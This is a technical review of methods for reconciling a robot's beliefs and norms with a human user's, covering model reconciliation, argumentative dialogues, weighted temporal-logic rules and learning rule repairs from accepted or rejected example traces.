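*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm whose user can replace its beliefs by correcting them. When the user asks why the robot cannot open a drawer, a language model compares her question with the robot's records and finds that the drawer is already recorded as open. She can reply "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the program overwrites the record. If the robot has missed an object, the program first looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails,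 it adds the object because she says it is there.

Besch and colleagues tested the explanations on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The program was right every time about objects the robot had not located and 79 percent of the time about unmet preconditions. Adding a glossary of the robot's odd names for things, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, raised the second figure to 92 percent. Its suggestions for recovering from a missed object were right in 78 percent of cases. These figures come from the researchers' own scenes rather than a user study.

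A system like this could help the user who had already paid for the watch online, because the robot's value for bought(watch) concerns one object at one time. It could not help with billing, because Besch and colleagues let the user correct only the robot's beliefs about the current scene. They exclude general knowledge because teaching it to the robot often takes an expert, and they leave mismatched goals to future work.

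A two-way method for norms would at least need to be able to delete the robot's own rules, and to have a reason for deleting one side's rule rather than the other's. The two directions in the billing dispute show that the size of the change doesn't provide that reason, but the origin of each belief might. The robot counted its money but only inferred that it had to pay first, so its belief about the money deserves more protection than its belief about the rule. The method would also have to allow for disputes in which neither side changes its rules, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what someone ought to do.

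### When the agent does not know what the person believes

The definitions above take KB_h as given, but a shopping robot has no list of its user's beliefs. Dung and Son (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, let the robot find out by proposing explanations and listening to the answers. Each proposal contains its plan and a set of corrections, and it tries small sets before large ones. The person can answer in four ways:

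- She accepts, because the plan is now the best one in her model too.
- She points out that some of the corrections are redundant, since her model already agrees with them.
- She replies that the plan cannot work, and names the step and condition that stand in the way.
- She offers a cheaper plan.

In their example, block a is sitting on block b, and the robot has to put b on a instead. It plans four steps. The person thinks one step is enough, so the robot tells her that it must be holding a block to stack it. She suggests picking up b first, and the robot explains that it can only pick up a block with nothing on top. She then agrees. Her model and the robot's still differ about how to unstack blocks, but their best plans now have the same length, so neither notices the difference until a later problem reveals it. In the same way, a person and an agent could agree about one shopping trip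 without noticing that they disagree about another rule.

The method assumes that both parties are truthful, share a vocabulary and understand each other perfectly. In the implementation, a program plays both the human and the robot. The method is also still one-way, because the robot uses the person's answers to choose which correction to send her next and never to revise its own beliefs.

Another approach represents the user's beliefs as probabilities. In the 2024 framework of Vasileiou and colleagues, each statement in the human's knowledge base has a weight, and the probability of a possible state of the world is proportional to exp(the sum of the weights of the statements true in it). Suppose the user is certain of everything except e, the statement that there was enough money. If e has weight 1, the robot estimates a probability of exp(1)/(exp(1) + 1), or about 73 percent, that she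 believes it. With weight 3, the estimate is about 95 percent. A good explanation raises the probability of the decision in her model while conflicting as little as possible with what she is likely to believe. The robot's knowledge base has no weights, which doesn't suit a learned norm, because the robot's inference is at least as uncertain as its model of the user.

Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, estimate the probabilities from the conversation. The agent starts by treating every combination of beliefs as equally likely. When it presents an argument, the person says how far she trusts it, and when she presents one, she says how certain she is. The agent converts her trust into a probability, using a curve from psychology that accounts for how people misjudge probabilities. It then adjusts its estimate so that the probabilities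 of the combinations that fit the argument add up to that value.

For example, if the user says with 90 percent certainty that the shop bills later, the robot assigns a total probability of 90 percent to the combinations in which she believes ¬p. If the robot then made the same point itself and her trust in it came out as a probability of 60 percent, its estimate that she believes ¬p would fall from 90 to 60 percent. This odd drop happens without anyone arguing against ¬p, because the latest argument always sets the total. Even a good estimate describes only what she believes about the shop, not whether the shop bills later.

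*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) is more sceptical of the whole approach. It concerns the moment when one worker takes over a task from another, and it rejects modelling the recipient's mind because nobody can verify the estimate. Its system instead reconciles reports about the state of the task and tracks where each one came from. A robot could do something similar with norms, recording that it inferred p from watching shoppers and heard ¬p from its user. It would then have the information about origins that a two-way method needs, without guessing what else the user believes.

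### Arguing in place of a single explanation

Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, treat explanation as a dialogue between the person and the agent. Neither side sees the other's knowledge base, but both can draw on everything said so far. An argument is a minimal consistent set of premises from which a claim follows, and a counterargument is another argument whose premises contradict the first. The person opens by querying a decision, then the two take turns using four permitted moves.

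| Move | Who may make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Person | About a premise the agent has used, if she does not already hold it and has not asked about it before |
| Support | Agent | In answer to a query, with an argument it has not yet given |
| Refute | Either | With a new counterargument to something the other has argued |
| Understand | Either | Only when no other move is available |

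The dialogue ends when the person has no queries or counterarguments left and makes the "understand" move. It always ends, because the knowledge bases are finite and nobody may repeat a move. She can make the "understand" move without agreeing with the agent, since the aim is for her to see why it decided as it did. As before, her knowledge base represents what she thinks is in the agent's.

Vasileiou and colleagues also prove that every dialogue that stops is successful, meaning that the decision follows from the person's knowledge base once she has adopted the agent's arguments and given up whatever contradicts them. This holds however good her objections were. In their worked example, the person makes the last counterargument, the agent has no reply, and both say that they understand. The update then deletes the statement her unanswered objection depended on. Similarly, if the shopping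 robot's user argued that she had an account and that account holders may pay later, and the robot could find no reply, the dialogue would count as a success and the robot would keep its rule.

To test the framework, the researchers asked people to find out why a household robot called Roomie had lost its internet connection. Of the 97 who finished, 49 read a single explanation that a program had chosen using assumptions about what they already knew. The other 48 could pick from four follow-up questions and stop when they liked.

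| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, everyone | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant, but the comparison overstates the benefit of the dialogue. The comprehension test had four questions with four options each, so random guessing would score 1.0 on average. A score of 0.30 suggests that the single explanation left out most of the answers and made wrong ones look plausible. Participants also chose how many questions to ask, so some of the gain among those who asked several may be because they were keener. Roomie was right throughout, so the study does not show what happens when a person has a valid objection.

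The researchers also ran the dialogue between two programs, with knowledge bases of up to 800,000 statements. In 62 of 64 settings, the dialogue brought the person's knowledge base closer to the agent's than a single explanation did. The largest setting took 556 moves and more than 14 minutes of computing, far more than a user would put up with. Closeness to the agent is a flawed measure of understanding, with the same weakness as the success theorem, because a user who gives up a correct belief scores higher than one who keeps it.

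### When the beliefs are temporal formulas

None of these systems reconciles two sets of temporal formulas, and no other published system seems to either. In principle, the logical version could be extended to temporal formulas. Vasileiou and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that their algorithm works for any language in which a program can decide whether a set of statements is satisfiable. LTL is such a language, although the test is harder than for propositional logic.

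The greater difficulty is that an agent's norms may conflict. If the shopping robot's knowledge base contained both of its rules as plain statements, along with the fact that it had money for only one item, it would be contradictory, and every decision would follow from it. A reconciliation therefore has to find the trace with the lowest violation cost under each side's facts and rules. This is closer to the original planning version, with violation cost in place of the cost of a plan. The reconciliation then looks for the smallest set of changes to the person's facts, formulas, weights and priorities that makes the robot's trace best by her standards too, or the smallest set on the robot's side that makes her trace best by its standards. This version could handle disputes about importance, which the three statements in the billing example cannot express. It would take a lot of computation,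 because ten differences allow 1,024 combinations of changes, and the robot has to plan again with all the rules to test each combination.

Comparing rules is also harder than comparing facts. The formulas G ¬stolen and ¬F stolen mean the same thing, but a program that compared their wording would report a difference. The program would have to test instead whether each formula implies the other. If "bought" means "paid for" and an item once paid for stays paid for, then every trace that satisfies the robot's rule, "pay before leaving", also satisfies the user's rule, "pay at some point". The robot can therefore add the user's rule without changing its behavior. When one formula does not imply the other, the test can return a trace that only one of them allows, which the program can show the user as a concrete example.

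The billing rule also depends on what happens after the trip in dispute. If the robot's trace ends when it leaves the shop with the watch unpaid, F paid(watch) is false on that trace, so the user's rule forbids the decision she is defending. To find that her rule permits the decision, the robot would have to plan to the end of the month and include the payment.

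## Changing the weight or priority of a rule

When a dispute turns out to be about how much a rule matters, the robot has to change a weight or a priority.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot has two rules: do not drive across a wet floor, and deliver every parcel. The only way to a ward is across a freshly mopped floor. Let A be the weight on crossing once and B the weight on each undelivered parcel. If the rules have equal priority, a robot with k parcels crosses when A is less than k times B.

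| How the robot ranks the rules | 1 parcel | 2 parcels | 3 parcels | 6 parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-floor rule has higher priority | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Equal priority, A = 5B | Stays | Stays | Stays | Crosses |
| Equal priority, A = 2.5B | Stays | Stays | Crosses | Crosses |
| Delivery rule has higher priority | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |

When a user says "the wet-floor rule matters less than you think", what that means depends on whether the wet-floor and delivery rules have equal priority. If they do, halving the wet-floor weight A from 5B to 2.5B lowers the number of parcels that justify a crossing from six to three. If the wet-floor rule has higher priority, moving it below the delivery rule makes the robot cross for a single parcel, which may be a much bigger change than the user wanted.

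Her judgments about particular cases can help the robot tell which she means. If she would cross for three parcels but not for one, ranking either rule above the other would contradict her, so the rules must have equal priority. But no list of cases can establish strict priority. If she would not cross for three, ten or fifty parcels, the robot learns only that A is at least 50B. To justify strict priority, she has to say something general, such as "never, however many there are". The Tufts dialogue system ranks every new rule first, so it would treat "please avoid wet floors" as "never cross a wet floor".

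### Planning when the rules conflict

The weights in Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum cleaner also have to work when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. The researchers wrote the formulas and weights by hand. At each time step, the robot chooses an action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. While a norm is suspended, the automaton that tracks it stays in the same state, as if that time step had not happened. The planner combines its model of the rooms with the automata for all the norms, then computes the policy with the lowest expected violation cost, counting each time step 1 percent less than the one before.

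Even with only the cleaning norm, the robot cannot fully satisfy it, because the human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot cleans for as long as it can, then suspends the norm to recharge, since an empty battery would suspend it permanently. When it meets a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate, accepting a penalty of 2.97 to avoid one of 200. When it finds broken glass and cannot warn anyone, it vacuums up the glass and accepts a penalty of 200, because leaving the glass for one step would carry a penalty of at least 5,001, given a one-in-eight chance that the human walks in. Kasenberg reported that the behaviour matched the researchers' intuition in every domain they tried, though this is only a modest test because they had also chosen the weights.

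The weights also determine how much risk the robot accepts. With 40,000 on injury and 200 on damage to itself, it would accept a one-off injury risk of up to one in 200 to avoid being damaged. Strict priority for the injury norm would rule this out, but then even a one-in-a-billion risk of injury would outweigh all the other norms together. Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed ranking norms by preference and using weights only among norms of equal rank, but left strict ordering to future work.

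### Turning a verdict into an inequality

Let Vᵢ(τ) be the amount by which a trace τ violates norm i, before weighting, and let wᵢ be the norm's weight. A person who thinks the robot should have followed τ′ instead of τ is claiming that

Σ wᵢVᵢ(τ′) < Σ wᵢVᵢ(τ).

The two traces determine the violation counts, so each verdict gives a linear inequality in the weights. If the outcomes are uncertain, expected counts replace the actual counts.

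"You should have crossed for three" means A < 3B, and "you were right not to for one" means A > B, so A/B lies between 1 and 3. The robot should therefore ask about two parcels, the only number for which it cannot yet predict her answer. If she would cross, A/B lies between 1 and 2; otherwise it lies between 2 and 3. If the range started at 1 to 65, six questions that each halved it would place A/B between two neighbouring whole numbers.

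Even then, the verdicts don't determine a unique weight. Multiplying A and B by ten changes no decision. A/B ratios of 1.2 and 1.8 also lead to the same behaviour on one wet floor, whatever the number of parcels. But with three parcels and two wet floors to cross, the robot crosses if 2A < 3B, which is true for 1.2 and false for 1.8. A robot that stored only 1.5 would decide this case without asking, whereas storing the whole range of ratios would let it detect that it needed to ask.

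With more than two norms, one complaint leaves even more room. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's last scenario, the robot interrupted a phone call to warn about broken glass and then left the glass on the floor. Suppose the human says, "You should have vacuumed it up and left me to my call." By the paper's figures, this means

w(damage) < 100 × w(cleaning) + 0.792 × w(interrupting).

The 100 is the discounted cost of leaving the glass for ever, and 0.792 is the discounted chance that the call is still going on. The weights are 200 for damage, 1 for cleaning and 5 for interrupting, so the inequality is false. It would become true if the weight on damage were lowered to 103, the weight on cleaning were raised to 2, or the weight on interrupting were raised to 127.

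The last change sounds closest to the complaint, but it could be dangerous. With a weight of 5, the robot would interrupt a call over a one-in-8,000 risk of injury. With a weight of 127, it would interrupt only if the risk was above about one in 315. Before changing the weight, the robot could ask whether she would want to be interrupted for a risk of one in 1,000.

The fault may also lie in how the robot discounts future violations. If each step counted 0.5 percent less than the one before, instead of 1 percent less, the total penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum it up without any change to its original weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

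### Computing weights from behaviour

The Tufts method for inferring weights from behaviour, which Kasenberg calls inverse norm conflict resolution, takes the norms as given. The recorded behaviour gives an observed policy π_obs, which describes how the demonstrator acts in each combination of world state and norm history. For any weights w, the planner can compute the policy π_w with the lowest expected violation cost. The method looks for

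w* = the w that minimises D(π_obs, π_w),

where D is relative entropy, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It searches by gradient descent, combined with a fixed-point iteration. Kasenberg's summary describes the method but reports no test of it.

Behaviour constrains the weights much as verdicts do. If a courier who acts on her own values crosses with five parcels, A is less than 5B. But if she always has five parcels, the robot can't tell whether she would cross with two. The method also fits all the recorded behaviour at once and doesn't treat corrections differently, so one complaint would count for little against a hundred recorded deliveries. A robot could instead require the weights to satisfy the complaint, and fit the recordings as well as that allows.

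Kasenberg left joint learning of norms and their weights to future work. For now, the weight learner can only adjust the weights of the norms in its set, even if the demonstrator follows a norm that the set lacks.

### Rules that nobody has ranked

A set of weights implies an exchange rate between every pair of rules, including pairs that nobody has compared. For example, the vacuum cleaner's weights imply that it should tolerate a one-in-8,000 risk of injury for the sake of a phone call, though nobody told it to. The agent could instead store only the rankings that someone has decided on.

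*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, which the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of hand-written rules with a priority order, and each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. The order is a pre-order, so one rule can outrank another, two rules can be equivalent, or they can be incomparable, meaning that the rulebook doesn't rank them. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example with six rules. Rules 3 and 4 are equivalent, neither is comparable to rule 5, and rule 6 has the lowest priority.

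If a dispute involves two incomparable rules, a person can rank them without contradicting anyone. Her ruling can still affect more rules than she intended. If she ranked rule 5 above rule 3, rule 5 would also outrank rule 4, because rules 3 and 4 are equivalent. Censi and colleagues worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints, and their results would help here. However, a priority order sets no rate for trading one rule off against another, so it cannot by itself express "cross for three parcels but not for one".

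### Learning weights from comparisons

Most people could not say what weight a rule should have, but they can say which of two drives they prefer. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) uses such choices to set the weights in hand-written traffic rules. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, which gives each drive a score for each rule. The score is positive if the drive obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size shows by how much. For two rules joined by "and", the weighted score is the smaller of w₁r₁ and w₂r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the rules' separate scores and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Each choice then becomes an inequality in the weights, because the preferred drive has to score higher.

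These weights work differently from the vacuum cleaner's. Suppose a drive obeys the distance rule with a score of 2 and the speed rule with a score of 3. The total is the smaller weighted score, so with both weights at 1 it is 2, and distance determines it. Doubling the weight on distance raises that rule's score to 4, so the total becomes 3 and speed determines it. Among drives that obey the rules, raising a rule's weight makes it less likely to determine the total. If the drive had broken the distance rule, though, doubling the weight would have lowered the total. A user who moved a slider marked "importance" could therefore get the opposite of what she wanted.

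Karagulle and colleagues simulated 100 lawful drives in each of two situations, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, and showed eight participants 50 pairs from each. The program sampled 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best. This random search predicted choices at least as well as a slower gradient search, which suggests that many different sets of weights fit the answers about equally well. The researchers also compared the method with two standard preference learners, a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine. The last two columns come from a separate safety test based on one participant's choices at the stop sign.

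| Method | Unseen choices predicted, stop sign | Unseen choices predicted, pedestrian | Lawful drive preferred to unlawful, trained on lawful drives only | Same, with unlawful drives added to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted temporal logic | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley-Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The 100 percent follows from the mathematics: all weights are positive, so they can never turn a negative score into a positive one, and an unlawful drive can never score higher than a lawful one. This is a good property for traffic law. But if a participant preferred a rolling stop to a full one, no weights could satisfy that choice, and the program would find weights that satisfied as many of the other choices as possible. With a norm that the agent has learned, and may have learned wrongly, a person disputing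 the rule could not override it through their choices.

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) replaces random sampling with a search that can find the best weights if it has enough time. It takes logarithms to turn each product of a weight and a score into a sum, so a standard optimisation program can handle the problem. In a simulation, a robot had to visit one of two areas and then a third without entering an unsafe zone. The preferences consisted of five comparisons between paths, and reversing one of them changed the robot's path. A single correction can therefore have a visible effect, at least when there are only four other comparisons.

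### When no weight fits

Suppose the hospital user says that the robot should have crossed for two parcels on Monday and was right not to cross for three on Tuesday. Then A must be less than 2B and more than 3B, which is impossible. She may have made a mistake, so the robot should first ask about one of the cases again. Karagulle and colleagues also repeated questions in 2023, showing participants the whole set of stop-sign questions twice. Every method was worse at predicting unseen choices for people whose answers were less consistent.

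If she stands by both verdicts, the robot has probably missed a difference between the two days. Perhaps Monday's parcels were medicines, in which case a separate rule and weight for medicines could make the verdicts consistent. But a robot that added a new distinction whenever verdicts conflicted could fit any set of them and would predict nothing, so it should ask her what was different before adding a distinction.

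A single verdict can reveal a missing rule. Suppose the robot delivers everything by a dry corridor and the user says it should have crossed the wet floor. Her verdict implies A < 0, which no positive weight satisfies. Something about the corridor matters to her that the robot's rules don't cover, perhaps that patients were sleeping there.

A missing rule can also go unnoticed because the weights of the other rules make up for it. Karagulle and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fitted a formula to Formula 1 results. Its five parts covered laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. They chose the weights that best reproduced the finishing orders at Monza in 2021, 2022 and 2024, then predicted the 2025 order. When they included cars that had failed to start or finish, the full formula ordered 85.3 percent of pairs of cars correctly in both the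 old races and the new one. Without the part about lap times, it got 90.2 percent right in the old races but only 64.7 percent in the new one. When they left those cars out, omitting lap times made no difference to the 2025 score, so the effect depends on the data.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) deals with a related problem, in which a person disputes the strength of a conclusion. It represents a decision as a graph of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument has a base score and each link has a weight between 0 and 1, and together these determine the strength of the final claim. The user sets a target strength. The program changes each weight by 0.00001 to measure how much the claim's strength changes, then adjusts all the weights in proportion to their effects. It repeats this until the strength is within 0.01 of the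 target.

The program reached its target in every test, on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments and on denser ones built like small neural networks. It averaged under 1.5 seconds on the first kind and at most 12.5 seconds on the second. But the target was always the midpoint of the range that the weights could reach, so every problem had a solution. The tests involved no human users, and Yin and colleagues left satisfying several demands at once to future work. A robot that receives a series of complaints would need to do this, because each new correction could otherwise undo an earlier one.

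Changing weights cannot always produce the strength a user wants. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a recommender gives a film a strength of 0.827, but a user thinks it should be 0.3. Arguments about the acting and the themes support the film, and one about the writing attacks it. Yin and colleagues report that removing all the weight from the acting lowers the strength only to 0.802. By their figures, also removing the weight from the themes and giving the attack its full weight would still leave the strength at about 0.78 or higher. To bring it down to 0.3, the user would have to change a base score or add a new argument to the graph.

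## Repairing a formula from examples the person accepts or rejects

Adding an exception to a rule requires changing its formula, not just its weight, and few people can write the new formula. But most people can tell whether the robot broke a rule on a particular trip. The robot can use these verdicts to find a better formula by listing the formulas that might be right and dropping every one that conflicts with a verdict. The remaining formulas are called the version space. To shrink it, the robot asks the person about a distinguishing trace, which one remaining formula allows and another forbids, so either answer eliminates at least one formula.

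### Which exception did she mean?

Suppose the shop keeps a basket of free sample bottles of lens cleaner by the door, with an assistant standing next to it. The robot leaves without one and cites rule 1, which forbids it to leave with anything it has not bought. The user replies that it should have taken a sample. Rule 1 therefore needs an exception:

⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o) ∧ ¬exception(o))

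The sample was free, it was cheap if "cheap" means under a dollar, and a staff member was present. Her verdict fits an exception for any one of these facts, or for two combinations of them, but these exceptions lead to different verdicts on other trips.

| The robot leaves with | Free | Cheap | Staff present | Free and staff present | Cheap and staff present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sample, nobody near the basket | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
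| An unpaid 50-cent lens cloth, assistant present | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An unpaid lens cloth, nobody around | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An unpaid watch, assistant present | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Deleting rule 1 would also fit her verdict and would allow all four trips, which brings the number of candidates to six. Suppose the robot first asks whether it may take the lens cloth while an assistant is present. If she says no, that rules out four candidates, leaving "free" and "free and staff present". The robot can then choose between them by asking about the unattended basket. If she says yes to the cloth, the other four candidates remain, and two more questions are enough to choose among them.

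This works only if the right exception is on the list. Suppose the robot has no proposition for "free". Its candidates are then "cheap", "staff present", "cheap and staff present", and deleting the rule. All four allow the robot to take the cloth while an assistant is present, so asking about that trip would not help it choose between them, and it never asks. Whatever it does ask, the robot ends up with "cheap" or "cheap and staff present", and under either exception it would pocket a lens cloth in front of an assistant. Its final rule would still agree with everything she had told it. To discover the gap, the robot would also have to ask about some trips on which its candidates agree.

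### An algorithm that chooses the questions

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) turns this search into an algorithm for LTL on finite traces. The person labels traces as acceptable or not and, if she can, answers a question in ordinary language, so she never has to read a formula. The algorithm learns a formula from scratch and was not designed for disputes.

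1. The person labels a few initial traces, ten in the experiments.
2. The program lists the formulas that agree with her labels, smallest first, up to a limit on their size and on how deeply they nest temporal operators. The smallest becomes its hypothesis.
3. It may ask once for a hint about the intended behaviour.
4. It picks a rival from the list and searches for a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis disagree. If there is none, the two mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
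5. If there is such a trace, the person labels it. The program drops every formula that her label contradicts. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
6. The program repeats steps 4 and 5 until it cannot tell any remaining formula apart from the hypothesis, then moves on to larger formulas. At the end, it can test its answer on random traces.

For step 4, the program first tries a stock of short traces. If the formulas agree on all of them, it extends a trace one step at a time and works out what each formula still requires of the remaining steps. For example, the norm learner of Kasenberg and Scheutz could not use a demonstrator's behaviour to distinguish "keep vacuuming until the room is clean" from "the room is eventually clean". If the robot spends the first step idle in a dirty room, the first formula is already false, while the second still requires the room to become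 clean. If the room is clean at the next step, the formulas disagree. The person's verdict on this two-step trace would settle whether the robot must keep vacuuming or only end up with a clean room.

Roy and Huang prove that the program finds a formula equivalent to the one the person has in mind if that formula is within the size limits, the program compares the hypothesis with every rival, its search for distinguishing traces never misses one, and every label is correct. After the initial traces, the number of questions is at most the number of different meanings among the listed formulas, minus one. That bound could be in the thousands or more, but in practice one label usually eliminates many formulas.

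The researchers tested the algorithm on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, it could ask about any trace, or sequence of events. The other 16 came from four simulated environments, such as an office and a taxi service, where it could ask only about traces that could occur. They ran it five times on each target, and all 180 runs succeeded when it compared every rival formula. Beyond the ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 questions when it could ask about any trace and 2.5 in the environments. For the largest targets, it listed up to 5.1 million formulas and took about eight seconds per run.

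The teacher in these tests was a program that evaluated the target formula, so it always answered immediately and correctly. Roy and Huang also set the size limit just above the size of each target, which is impossible when the norm is still unknown. They leave human users and wrong labels to future work.

The environments also limit what the program can learn. In the taxi simulation, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver him" are true of the same possible traces, because a taxi can't deliver someone it has not picked up. The program therefore treats them as one formula. Similarly, if a shop kept everything free in the same basket, the program could not distinguish "free" from "in the basket". This would matter only if the shop changed that arrangement.

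### What hints add

When a person rejects a trace, the program doesn't learn why. Roy and Huang's program can therefore first ask about the type of fault, for example "Is something required missing?", and then about the details. In one of their examples, a user wants a robot to follow every pickup with a delivery, with no other pickup in between. She tells the program that the object should be delivered after a pickup. This is only part of her rule, but it reduces the labels she has to give from 20 to 16.

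The program can use a hint to decide which rivals to compare first, or to search only the formulas that fit it. The second use saves more labels. Correct hints about the type of fault cut the number of labels by 10 percent for unrestricted traces and by 16 percent in the environments. But the program widens a restricted search only if no formula in it fits the labels. With wrong hints, it found the target in only 74 of 100 unrestricted runs and 43 of 80 environment runs, even though every label was correct. When wrong hints changed only the order of comparison, every run found the target.

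The person disputing a norm usually gives such a hint without being asked. "You should have taken a sample, they're free" contains both a verdict and a reason. The results suggest the robot should use the reason to decide what to ask first and keep the other exceptions on its list, in case she meant something slightly different.

### Starting from a disputed norm

Roy and Huang's program begins with no rule, but the robot already has one, and the complaint is the first counterexample to it. The robot could therefore skip the ten initial traces and start with the disputed norm, the complaint, and the formulas closest to that norm that agree with the complaint.

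The difference matters because the time and memory needed to search from scratch grow quickly with formula size. For a single item, rule 1 is G((leave ∧ holding) → bought). By Roy and Huang's measure, which counts operators and propositions, it has size 6. Adding the exception gives G((leave ∧ holding) → (bought ∨ free)), which has size 8. The largest targets in their tests had size 7 and used three propositions. When they raised the size limit to 9, a single run listed 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The free-sample rule needs at least four propositions, or six if the robot also considers "cheap" and "staff present". If it considers only small changes to rule 1, it can start with the six candidates above.

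The robot could also assume that most of its old rule is right. If the user complains only that an exception is missing, every trip that rule 1 allowed should still be allowed, so the robot need not ask about those trips. But limiting the size of the change can exclude the right answer. If customers pay at the end of the month, the formula needs an F ("eventually") operator, which rule 1 lacks and no exception can supply. The robot would then have to allow changes to the temporal operators too, and consider a longer list of candidate formulas.

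It would also be risky to compare the disputed rule with only its nearest rivals. Roy and Huang tried stopping as soon as none of the top three rivals produced a question. When they ranked rivals by behavioral similarity to the hypothesis, this succeeded in only 64 of 100 unrestricted runs, because the top three were often the same formula written differently. When they put the rivals whose traces split the list most evenly first, it succeeded in all 100 unrestricted runs but only 64 of 80 runs in the environments.

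In Roy and Huang's setting, each label concerns one formula, but a person shown a shopping trip will judge everything about it. She might reject a trip with a free sample because the bottle would leak in the robot's bag. If the robot took that as a judgment of rule 1, it would drop the correct exception for free samples. It should therefore ask specifically whether taking the sample would break rule 1, and apply her other objections to other rules. Even a correct exception can make rule 1 conflict with those other rules, so the robot has to check for conflicts separately.

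### Demonstrations, counterexamples and comments

In three interactive systems, the person does something other than label traces that a program has chosen. DialogueSTL, from *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022), turns a sentence and a demonstration into a formula. In *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026), a person corrects rules for an agent in Minecraft. The translator in *Feedback Makes Perfect* restates each formula in English for the person to comment on. All three systems deal with instructions that someone has just given, not with norms learned from behaviour.

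| System | What the person supplies | Who did so in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialogueSTL | One or two demonstrations, and answers about order and timing | A program with fixed rules | Exactly the right formula for 71 to 100 percent of paraphrases, depending on the sentence, after one to three answers |
| CEDAR | Traces that the current rule judges wrongly | One of the paper's authors | Three rules learned, with 8, 5 and 4 counterexamples |
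| Closed-loop translator | Comments on an English restatement | Human participants | Participants accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions |

DialogueSTL gets most of its examples without asking for them. For "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", it first lists nine formula templates, then asks whether the tasks have to happen in that order. A yes removes six of the nine. It then asks for time limits, and tests the remaining formulas against the demonstration and shortened copies of it. It counts the shortened copies as failures because it assumes that people stop demonstrating once the task is done.

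Treating a shortened demonstration as a failure works for tasks but not for prohibitions. If the robot never leaves with an unpaid item during a whole trip, it doesn't do so during the first half either, so a shortened lawful trip is still lawful. For constraints, Mohammadinejad and colleagues have the user demonstrate a violation as well. Their program's question about timing also produces odd prohibitions. When it asks how long the robot should avoid walls, the simulated user answers 1,000 seconds, and the resulting formula doesn't restrict the robot after that.

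CEDAR stores a rule as an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them, rather than as a formula. For the rule "sleep at night", a language model answers routine questions about which sequences of events obey the instruction, and the program builds an automaton from the answers. If a person sees the automaton accept a bad sequence or reject a good one, she supplies that sequence with the correct label. The program looks for the first point where the automaton treats two histories as the same even though they lead to different verdicts. It uses the events after that point to tell them apart, then rebuilds the automaton. Learning the sleeping rule took eight counterexamples and produced an automaton with nine states.

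The program can then combine this automaton with the one for a task, such as mining diamonds, so that the agent takes only actions that both allow. In five trials, the agent found a diamond and obeyed the sleeping rule every time. Two agents that write their own code never managed both in the same trial, even when the researchers added a check that prompted them to sleep at night. Five trials are few, but the check failed because it ran only when a piece of code had finished, so the agent could still be working after dark. The method guarantees only that the agent follows the automaton, so if the automaton misrepresents the instruction, the agent will follow the wrong rule just as reliably.

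CEDAR's drawback in a dispute is that the person has to notice the error and produce the trace herself, while Roy and Huang's program finds the trace for her. A nine-state automaton is also hard to cite in conversation. Any LTL formula on finite traces can be converted into an automaton, but some automata have no equivalent formula, so the robot could not always turn its repaired norm back into a formula.

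Of these methods, the closed-loop translator relies most on language and least on logic. It did worst on the food-delivery instruction, repeating the same wrong formula until the ten rounds ran out. The restatements had shown the user exactly what was missing, so the weak part was the language model doing the translation, which had only three billion parameters. Participants using that model accepted a formula in half of their sessions, compared with 92.5 to 100 percent for the four strongest models.

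A program that keeps a version space could not have got stuck in this way, because it discards any formula that allows a trace the user has rejected. But it could not have found the right formula either, because the delivery instruction has size 16 by Roy and Huang's measure, even without its time limits, and their program can list only much smaller formulas.

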